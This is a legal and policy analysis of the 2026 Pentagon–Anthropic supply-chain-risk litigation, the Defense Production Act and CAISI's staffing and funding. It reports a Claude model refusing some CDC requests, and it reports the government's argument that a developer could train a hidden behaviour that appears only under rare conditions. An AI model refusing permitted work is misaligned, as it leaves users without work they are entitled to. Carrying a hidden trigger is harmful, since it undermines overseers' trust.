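The older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, originated in a 2010 defence bill. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Congress feared that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The statute covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and weapons. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it.

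The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that Congress passed the Act with foreign-controlled companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei in mind. But the statute's definition covers "any person", and its list of threats ends with "otherwise manipulate" where the older law has "otherwise subvert", and this wording decided Anthropic's second case.

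| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An adversary | Any person |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | The statute requires none | 30 days to respond, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| Effect on contractors | They cannot use the supplier in work on national security systems | They cannot use the supplier's products in the agency contracts that the order covers |
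| Court | A federal district court, though the statute limits review when officials keep their reasons secret | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

Neither statute gives officials control over a contractor's private business. Suppose a company writes radar software for the Pentagon and booking software for an airline. The Pentagon can stop it from using Claude on the radar software, but not on the booking software. When the government wanted a broader ban on contractors' use of Huawei equipment, Congress passed a separate law in 2018.

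Officials had rarely used these powers before the Anthropic case. Endrias and Rozenshtein found one earlier publicly reported case, a 2025 order that kept Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, out of intelligence contracts.

### The orders against Anthropic

In a social media post on February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He posted the order more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline for the company to accept the Pentagon's contract terms. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition.

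In a post of his own, Hegseth then told his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, his order would have barred Amazon and Google, both Pentagon contractors, from supplying Anthropic's computing power.

The Pentagon completed the paperwork afterwards. On March 2, its technology chief, Emil Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract, finished a four-page memorandum on the risk. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the danger had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed designations under both statutes the next day. On March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

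Agencies had already begun to comply. The General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management cut off access on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury and other departments followed. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the orders. The company estimated that the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

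Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9, and on March 26 Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the social media orders and the section 3252 designation. Lin (2026) left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to another provider by lawful means. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim at summary judgment, which decides claims without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute.

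**Free speech.** To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then has to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway.

Lin considered Amodei's public arguments about AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to be speech on a matter of great public concern. She relied on the officials' own words as evidence of their motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had counted the company's public statements as part of the risk in his memorandum.

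Pentagon lawyers replied that the department made the designation because Anthropic had tried to restrict the military's use of its models, not because the company had disagreed openly, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). They said the Pentagon would not have kept negotiating if speech had been the problem. Lin concluded the opposite. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and in that time the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret facility clearance. Nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

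The timing alone would not settle the question, because Amodei's statement of February 26 both criticised the Pentagon's position and rejected its terms, and an order the next day could have been a response to either. Michael's memorandum is much better evidence, because he wrote it to justify the designation and still complained in it about the press.

Courts apply a more lenient test when the government reacts to speech as an employer or a customer. Lin held that this test did not apply, because the orders reached well beyond the government's own contracts. She added that Anthropic would have won even under that test.

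**Due process.** The Fifth Amendment generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government damages its reputation and takes away a legal right. Lin found that Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work. She relied partly on *Hesai*, a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier about a firm the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. Officials can act before giving notice in an emergency, such as when a terrorist group might move its money, but Lin found none here.

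A chance to respond would have mattered, because Michael had misunderstood the technology. Anthropic showed that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a Claude model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. A new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before installing. The government did not dispute this. Officials' fear that a vendor could switch off a model in wartime did not apply to the product the Pentagon was excluding, though it may be reasonable for some commercial services.

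**Arbitrary action.** Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. They therefore asked Judge Lin to treat the post announcing it as having no legal effect. She refused because Hegseth had called his decision final and effective immediately, and contractors had started to reconsider their dealings with the company.

She also held that section 3252 did not fit Anthropic, because she read the statute as covering hidden sabotage by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its contract terms openly. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure would work, but the record did not discuss any. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it. His reasons also changed during the lawsuit. On March 17 he warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation,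 and a week later he discussed only the risk of future updates.

Judge Lin stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order because it was retaliation and gave Anthropic no hearing. She rejected the company's claim that the order violated the separation of powers, saying it had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. Her ruling therefore leaves open whether a president may tell every agency to stop buying from one company for a lawful reason.

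Lin set aside the designation and said that a permanent injunction would follow. She also refused the government's request for a seven-day pause.

### The government's case for deference

Courts usually give officials some latitude to predict threats to national security. Officials have experience and secret information that judges lack, and they have to deal with the consequences if a threat turns out to be real. The government argued that assessing supply-chain risk required this kind of prediction.

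The government's better argument was about trust. Nobody can tell from a model's weights everything it will do, and a developer might train in a behaviour that appears only under rare conditions, so a customer has to rely partly on the developer's good faith. The government cited two incidents as reasons to doubt Anthropic. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, and an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation.

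In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a related objection for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the vendor of a critical tool reserves control over its lawful military uses.

Lin answered that any AI vendor could hide a flaw in a model, and that the government had no evidence Anthropic intended to. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the military operation. If officials still distrusted Anthropic, they could stop buying from it.

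The government replied that refusing to buy directly from Anthropic would not keep Claude out of products that other contractors sell to the Pentagon. Lin cited a purchasing rule that stops contractors from hiring excluded companies as subcontractors, but the rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf items, which might include Claude. The Pentagon could still keep Claude out of those products by writing a requirement into its contracts. However, section 3252 deals with subcontractors directly, so the government's argument deserved more attention than it received.

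### Why the Pentagon's designation still stood

After losing in Lin's court, Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. He was right, because Lin had ruled on only one of the two designations. The other was made under section 4713. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Congress sends challenges under that section straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring a separate case there.

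On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The three judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted by MeriTalk). They did not decide whether the designation was legal. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3, and Anthropic challenged that decision too, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

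On September 25, the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. Katsas read "manipulate" to cover arranging or controlling how a product works, even without a bad motive. He reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training it to refuse certain tasks. He saw no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his view that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

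The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter a model already running on Pentagon systems. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited the earlier refusals, although Anthropic had resolved them.

Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons complicate this reasoning. Lin found that the company enforced these limits in the Pentagon's version of Claude only through its contract and had no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas relied on what Anthropic trains into its models. Both can be right, since training may lead a model to refuse some tasks while a contract forbids others. But if the Pentagon's real objection was to the two contractual limits, a finding about training does not fully address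 that objection.

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, but they disagree about retaliation. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion about section 3252, which applies only if an adversary is involved. His majority, however, rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon had punished it for its views. Neither court can overrule the other. Appeals from Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states.

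The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" is defensible, because in 2018 Congress wrote "any person" when it could have copied "an adversary" from the older law, and it chose a milder verb than that law used. But "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and courts often interpret a general word in light of the words around it. A stronger, practical objection is that every frontier developer could fit the definition, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials may now be able to use the Act against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs.

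The required findings still limit officials somewhat, because officials must say why exclusion is necessary and why nothing milder would work. But the same court accepted Hegseth's finding that exclusion was the only reasonable option, even though the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude and used its contracts to tell contractors to stop buying it too.

### The appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also objected that Hegseth had not given the advance notice that section 4713 normally requires. The majority had called such lapses harmless, reasoning that a chance to respond would not have changed his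 mind.

That objection may be Anthropic's best argument for a rehearing, because appeals courts rehear cases partly to keep their decisions consistent. In *Hesai*, the same court refused to assume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. The panel's third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had dissented, and former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who backed the rehearing request.

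On November 18, the administration urged the full D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No settlement or decision on the request appears to have become public by early December. If the court denies the request, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

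In California, Lin's permanent injunction was in place after the September ruling. The government's appeal of her March injunction had been on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit decided. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin about retaliation, two appeals courts will have reached opposite conclusions about the same officials' motives, which would give the Supreme Court more reason to hear the dispute.

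For now, civilian agencies may buy Claude, while the Pentagon may remove it and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, though they may still use it for other customers. Even the Pentagon has made exceptions. Lin cited news reports from April that the NSA, a Pentagon agency, had started using Anthropic's Mythos model.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to supply something. When Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, he said he might declare the company essential to national security. Lin later counted this threat against the government, because an official who considers a company essential cannot easily claim to fear sabotage from it.

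Under section 101 of the Act, the president can require a company to accept contracts that he considers necessary for national defence, and to fill them before other customers' orders. The military routinely gives its purchases this priority, and suppliers call them rated orders. Wilfully refusing one is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. Another section protects a company from damages if it has to break a private contract to comply.

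The regulations let a supplier reject a rated order in some circumstances. It may do so if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for an item it does not supply. How far the Act could have forced Anthropic to go therefore depends on what officials ordered:

- **Faster delivery of an existing model.** This is the ordinary use of the Act. If Anthropic already sold the government a version of Claude, officials could probably put their order ahead of a bank's.
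- **The same model without the two limits.** Anthropic would argue that its usage policy is a regular term of sale. The government would reply that the exception covers matters such as price and payment, since otherwise any supplier could escape the Act by writing its own conditions. Both readings are plausible.
- **A retrained model.** Officials would argue that the Act covers services and that Anthropic already trains special models for government customers. Anthropic would answer that a model without its safeguards is a product it does not supply.

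Forced retraining seems the hardest of these to defend. It would require engineers to create something new, and they could resign because the section excludes contracts of employment. Anthropic could also argue that the First Amendment protects its training choices because they express its values, although courts have hardly considered the question. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that an emergency law letting the president "regulate" imports did not authorise tariffs. Endrias and Rozenshtein use that decision against the section 3252 designation. It would also help a company argue that Congress did not authorise the government to redesign AI models through a law on industrial mobilisation.

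The two disputed uses might not have required retraining. According to Lin, the limits in the Pentagon's version were contractual, so officials mainly needed Anthropic to give up its right to object. An order to retrain would matter more if a developer had trained its model to refuse such uses.

Officials can also use the Act to obtain information. Section 705 lets the president demand records, inspect them and issue subpoenas. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put Biden's reporting requirement into practice. Companies training, or planning to train, models with more than 10^26 computing operations would have had to report every quarter, describing their security and the results of their safety tests. Commerce never finalized the rule.

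The legal doubt was about its purpose. Officials have long used section 705 to study whether American industry can supply the military. A survey of whether developers can provide reliable models for defence is consistent with that use, but a permanent system for monitoring the safety of all large models is harder to justify on that basis, particularly when it covers developers that do no military work.

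The powers to compel a company, through rated orders or demands for information, are also temporary. In 2018, Congress extended them to September 30, 2025, so any order issued in December 2026 would need a later extension. Congress exempted the Act's antitrust defence for voluntary agreements from the expiry date. Hegseth made his threat five months after the powers were due to expire, which suggests that he considered them available, but a company that received an order would first check whether they had been extended.

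### What officials can do to a supplier that disagrees

Officials can stop buying from a company whose terms they dislike, as Lin said in both of her main rulings. Under the D.C. Circuit's decision, the Pentagon can also keep that company's models out of its contractors' military work, even if the company is American and acted in good faith. The Pentagon cannot forbid contractors to deal with the company in private business, since its own lawyers conceded that no statute allows this. In Lin's view, it also cannot punish a company for criticising the government. But the D.C. Circuit has made it harder for a company to win a retaliation claim when officials can point to a technical risk.

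Suppliers that only use a developer's model are also at risk. A small firm that built its Pentagon product on Claude may have to replace the model, although it took no part in the dispute. That gives the firm a reason to avoid developers that might quarrel with the Pentagon. Other developers may give up contractual limits to avoid such a quarrel, so an exclusion can influence companies that officials never name.

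The threat of exclusion is stronger because courts take time to act. Trump's and Hegseth's orders were in force for almost five weeks before Lin's first injunction took effect on April 2, and one Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout. The D.C. Circuit noted in April that Anthropic could not recover such losses from the government even if it eventually won.

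Officials can also learn from the rulings how to defend the next exclusion. Hegseth announced his decision before anyone had assessed the risk, and he and Michael wrote of their anger at Anthropic's public statements. An official who used section 4713, completed the technical assessment first and never mentioned the company's views would leave a judge much less evidence of retaliation, whatever the motive.

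## Budgets, rivalry and careers inside the government

Hegseth had both exclusion statutes available throughout 2025, but he used neither against Anthropic until he and the company fell out publicly. The law alone therefore does not explain when officials act. They also respond to rivals in other agencies, to executives who can call the president, and to shortages of staff and computers.

### How the May draft became the June order

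Executive Order 14409 began as a stricter proposal. Members of the administration had considered requiring early government access to new models, and some officials wanted government contracts to require a review before release, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*. The article cited a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies in which 82% of voters supported early access.

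By May, testing under the draft executive order on AI security was voluntary. The draft would have given the NSA, Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Trump planned to sign the order on May 21 but called off the signing hours beforehand.

David Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March, but he could still call the president and did so that day, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes an unnamed source as saying that Sacks "hated" the order and that Trump "just hates regulation". Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the order and found sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in Vice President Vance's office. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they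 favoured voluntary vetting.

The lobbying firm BGR describes a general fear that a voluntary system would later become mandatory. That fear seems to explain Musk's opposition better than a refusal to have models tested, because his company xAI had agreed to CAISI's tests about two weeks earlier. The fear is also plausible because later officials can build on an executive order.

Trump signed a revised order in private on June 2. The table combines BGR's comparison of the two versions with Gizmodo's copy of the draft.

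| Provision | Draft of May 21 | Order signed on June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | Voluntary, for up to 90 days | Voluntary, for up to 30 days |
| Commerce's place in the consultations | Other agencies consult the director of NIST | Other agencies consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury forms it within 30 days | The same |

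Some industry officials had pushed to cut the draft's limit from 90 days to 14. Trump cut it to 30, so they got most of the reduction they wanted.

Some accounts describe a bigger retreat. binarybreakaway (2026), in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, argues that the draft would have had the government vet models, whereas the signed order mentions only access to them, but this argument relies on early news reports about the draft. BGR, which quotes the draft itself, found only two notable differences, the shorter window and the new role for the commerce secretary. Sean Cooksey, a BGR executive and former counsel to Vance, concluded that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over timing but "lost the war". CSIS, a Washington think tank, takes the signed order as proof that accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, were still in charge in *New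 Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Cooksey's reading fits the text better, because the officials who wanted a review kept nearly all of its structure.

Although NIST's director already works for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the change to Commerce's role lets Lutnick settle the department's position before NIST speaks to the NSA. There appears to be no public record of who asked for the change. Ten days after the signing, Lutnick sent Anthropic the export control letter without an interagency review, so Commerce could also act alone.

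CAISI gained little from its parent department's stronger position. When the White House launched the Gold Eagle clearinghouse in July, it named Commerce as a participant but not CAISI, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Rivalry may explain the omission, or officials may have preferred people who fix ordinary software to people who test models.

### Four days at CAISI

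In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. He moved across the country and gave up equity in Anthropic to take the job. SecureWorld reports that he left the job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. According to MeriTalk, the *Washington Post* reported that the White House had only just realised where he used to work.

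Commerce gave a gentler account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The department said it was still processing Burns's appointment when it picked someone else, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. The accounts differ on whether he had started, but none includes a complaint about his competence.

The objection to Burns seems to have been about loyalty in a dispute, not about his testing a former employer's models. That conflict of interest is a reasonable worry, but he had reduced it by giving up his equity, and no report mentions an objection to his time at OpenAI, whose models CAISI also tests.

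His removal could also discourage other candidates. Only a few companies train frontier models, so many of the people who understand them best have worked at one. A researcher at any of those companies now has to consider that the White House could quarrel with her employer just as she moves to Washington.

Poor relations may have affected decisions about Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the administration's thinking, who said the company and the White House seemed to "speak in different languages". But the article also reports a security reason for the June export controls. The White House said it first threatened them after learning that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos.

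The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* notes that the government called Anthropic a supply-chain risk but had not done the same to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which several agencies had banned. This difference also suggests a political motive, though the comparison is imperfect because the Pentagon was using Claude on classified networks and had no similar need to remove DeepSeek.

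### CAISI's leader, money and legal standing

Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned after three months, which Commerce confirmed to Axios on July 20. The administration did not disclose why. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November he still held both posts, and the centre had no permanent leader (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carrying an Associated Press report).

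That report puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* gives a total of $30 million since 2024, consistent with that rate. By its count, Canada had committed $36 million to its own institute, Singapore $39 million and Britain more than $330 million. Although the America First Policy Institute supports Trump's AI policy, it calls CAISI "chronically underfunded" and recommends a budget of $50 million to $100 million a year.

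CAISI has 20 to 30 full-time employees. Trump's AI Action Plan assigned it 15 tasks, from testing models for chemical and biological dangers to organising a hackathon, which leaves at most two people per task on average. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, raised the question of whether CAISI could have kept up with the reviews in the May draft, noting that developers had once released six models in three months. If 25 people divided their time equally among six models, each model would get about four people for three months. A longer review period would let testers run slower experiments, but CAISI would still have the same number of staff.

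CAISI had no permanent legal standing in May, and Congress does not appear to have given it any since. An administration can therefore rename the centre, redirect its staff or close it without a vote in Congress. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to write CAISI into law, partly so that a future president cannot assign it work on diversity. Democrats would probably give other reasons, but their interest in independent testing also gives them grounds to support a permanent centre.

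### Pay, hiring and borrowed experts

In 2025, the ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200, and the limit for the most senior officials was $250,600. The median software engineer at an AI company earned more than $500,000, according to figures the America First Policy Institute took from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data from employees.

Bonuses do little to close the pay gap with industry. An agency can add up to 50% to a salary with approval from the Office of Personnel Management, but total pay generally cannot exceed $250,600. The full bonus would bring an engineer at the top of the ordinary scale to $292,800, but the limit would reduce that to $250,600, about half the industry median. The personnel office can lift the limit for certain "critical" positions, so its director, Scott Kupor, who is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, could raise some salaries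 without waiting for Congress.

People also join the government for reasons other than money. Kupor's office announced the US Tech Force in December 2025 to place about 1,000 technologists at a time in agencies for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, or about 35 for each place. That is good evidence that many technologists would accept lower pay for a while, but weaker evidence that the few hundred people who could find a hidden fault in a frontier model would. Agencies have to pay the fellows from their existing budgets, so a manager who wants one may have to give up something else.

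In NSPM-11, Trump ordered a talent reserve to give national security agencies another source of AI expertise. The America First Policy Institute proposes a similar "Tech Force Reserve" whose members would keep their private-sector jobs. They would serve as special government employees, who can work for the government for up to 130 days a year.

Conflict-of-interest law generally bars federal employees, including temporary ones like these borrowed experts, from working on matters that affect their own finances. A Google engineer who joined the reserve while owning $2 million of the company's shares could help the Coast Guard search its maintenance records. But she probably could not judge whether Google's next model was too dangerous to release, or evaluate a competing model from OpenAI, because either result could affect the value of her shares. She could sell them, but many people would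 not do that for half a year's work.

Officials can waive the rule, as the White House did in 2025 for Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI and still had technology investments. Waivers bring in people with current knowledge but make their advice harder to trust. The reserve will therefore be more useful for helping agencies adopt AI than for testing the developers its members work for.

### Budget rules and classified computers

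The Pentagon has to label most spending as research, procurement or maintenance, a system its staff call the "color of money". An AI service can need all three at once, because the vendor develops, delivers and repairs it continuously. The America First Policy Institute reports that purchases of AI and software routinely wait months while officials work out which money they may use. Developers release new models so often that a model can be superseded during the delay. A pilot scheme begun in 2019 lets some programmes use a single fund.

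Few government technology buyers have had much training in AI. Congress ordered an AI training programme for federal buyers in 2022, but it had fewer than 15,000 registrations in 2024, while the Pentagon alone has 186,000 procurement staff. Buyers who cannot judge a model have good reason to choose a familiar vendor or accept a developer's own test results.

Officials also need secure computers for classified work. In 2025, Central Command, which runs US military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips for its classified network. Its chief data officer said he knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much classified computing power. Commercial data centres built that year often held tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips.

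That comparison probably overstates the shortage, because the military also rents classified computing from companies such as Amazon. But the Government Accountability Office has also reported a shortage, according to the America First Policy Institute, and it is worst at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The institute proposes secure data centres with at least 100,000 H100 chips, perhaps within 18 months. Until agencies have more of their own computing capacity, they will depend on technology companies for both the models and the machines that run them. The computing power that Anthropic promised the government in July would let officials run more tests, but officials who test models on a developer's computers have a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

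### Agencies that kept using Claude

The dispute with Anthropic showed how hard it can be for the government to stop using a model. Around the time Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude, the military was using Anthropic's AI to find targets in Iran. By early May, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos and CAISI had renegotiated its testing agreement with the company.

None of this proves that the Pentagon could not manage without Anthropic. Trump gave it six months to switch, which is a normal length of time to replace software that other systems rely on, and there are no public figures on how much agencies used Claude after February. The best evidence of dependence is that the NSA began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model, despite strong political reasons to avoid it. The NSA would have wanted to know what Mythos could do to American networks.

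The company's leverage over an agency depended on the agency's work. The General Services Administration cut off access on the day of Trump's order, presumably because office staff can write memos with another company's model. An agency defending classified networks had fewer substitutes, which gave the company more leverage, but only briefly, because by late June officials thought GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos 5.

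A developer therefore has the most leverage in the weeks or months when its model can do something important that no other model can. Officials can improve their bargaining position by keeping several vendors under contract and not building systems around one model. If another developer objected to a use of its model, officials could then move ordinary work elsewhere, but they might still have to bargain over a new capability that only that developer had.

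### Who gets blamed

Officials prefer speed, possibly because a visible delay hurts their careers more than a danger that never materialises. A company knows when the government has held up its product, and its chief executive can complain the same day, but nobody may ever know that a review prevented a cyberattack.

Suppose an official can hold a model back for 30 days to fix a flaw. She is certain that the delay will bring complaints, which would do one unit of damage to her career. Allowing the release carries a 2% chance of a serious attack that would do her 20 units of damage, so her expected damage is 0.4 units and allowing it is safer for her. The public may be much worse off, because she does not count its losses from an attack. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning can apply when complaints are certain and harm is unlikely.

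The abandoned signing of the order in May supports this explanation. Officials had worked on the order for weeks, and its opponents stopped it within hours. Trump said afterwards that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Superiors can also measure the delay when Pentagon staff miss Hegseth's 30-day target for delivering new models.

But Trump signed almost the same order 12 days later. Lutnick then forced Anthropic to take two models offline for more than two weeks and kept his job. This is limited evidence against the explanation, because the administration already distrusted Anthropic. The staggered release of GPT-5.6 is better evidence, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House and officials still asked it to hold back a finished model. No public case shows an official losing a job for delaying a release or for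 ignoring a risk that did not materialize, and Burns, whose removal is the best documented, was removed for other reasons.

Officials can also get into trouble for being too lenient, as they did in November 2026 when Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, while lawmakers were asking whether the chip company had complied with export controls. Nvidia's board said it had received "input" from senior officials. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collected the responses. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, said of Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that it appeared "they knowingly allowed this to happen". Democrats demanded sworn testimony from both men. Three Republican House committee chairmen said the reinstatement did not remove the national security threats.

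The Nvidia case counts against the idea that officials can only be blamed for slowness. But it fits the narrower claim about unrealised risks, because lawmakers criticised Lutnick and Bessent after a suspected failure had become public. An official who allows a dangerous release can still hope to avoid blame because nothing goes wrong.

### What the midterms change

Congressional committees can make that choice riskier for officials by finding out what they knew. When Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, their committee chairs will be able to subpoena emails, test results and witnesses. If the official in the example had received a written warning about the flaw, she would have to expect a committee to find the warning after an attack. If that raised the damage an attack would do to her from 20 units to 80, her expected damage from allowing the release would rise to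 1.6 units. This is more than the certain damage from the delay, so she would hold the model back.

The new chairs have promised to use these powers. AP's *Democratic sweep of Congress ushers in a new era* reports that Robert Garcia, who expects to lead the House Oversight Committee, told the administration to "lawyer up". Jim Himes, the likely chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to a defence industry association in September to remind its members that they must respond to Congress, according to National Law Review's *The Blue Tsunami*. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that senior House Democrats have also asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The developers could ignore that request while Democrats were in the minority, but from January a chair can follow it with a subpoena.

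More oversight could also make officials more secretive. A tester who expects Congress to read her emails may raise a concern by phone instead, and her superiors may classify more of the results. Committees with cleared staff can still see much classified material, but they cannot easily use it in a public hearing. Officials may also struggle to tell what the committees want. Democrats have criticized Commerce both for restricting Anthropic by private letter and for being too lenient with Nvidia. Both criticisms can be fair, but a cautious official might respond by avoiding any decision that carries her name.

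Democrats will find it much harder to change the law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats with 54 seats would need six Republicans. To override a veto, they would need 13 Republican senators and dozens of Republicans in the House. Funding CAISI may be easier than regulating developers, because the money could go into a spending bill that Trump has other reasons to sign.

Officials may also disagree about what voters wanted. In an NBC exit poll cited in MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Vance blamed the defeat on the war with Iran, and Trump acknowledged that it had hurt his party. A Republican official who accepts that explanation has little reason to change course on AI.

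Trump still decides whether most of these officials keep their jobs. After the election he said he was not considering replacing Hegseth, who faces a threat of impeachment. The House can impeach a cabinet member by a simple majority, but removal takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A hostile committee can embarrass officials and expose their mistakes, but it will struggle to end their government careers while they have the president's confidence.

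## Company proposals for binding federal rules, and the voluntary accord

When the new Congress takes up AI, it will already have proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it would regulate. Both have asked for federal laws that would make developers submit their most powerful models for testing before release, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release. Both have also signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises that Trump prefers to a law.

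### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on June 2, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. OpenAI asked Congress to make CAISI permanent and, once the centre had enough staff, to require a CAISI evaluation before the public release of the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would also publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by statute, the developer could release the model without penalty.

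SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI wanted a civilian agency in charge, while Trump had assigned the NSA to assess the risks. Reuters reported that in September, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI again pressed for mandatory national rules.

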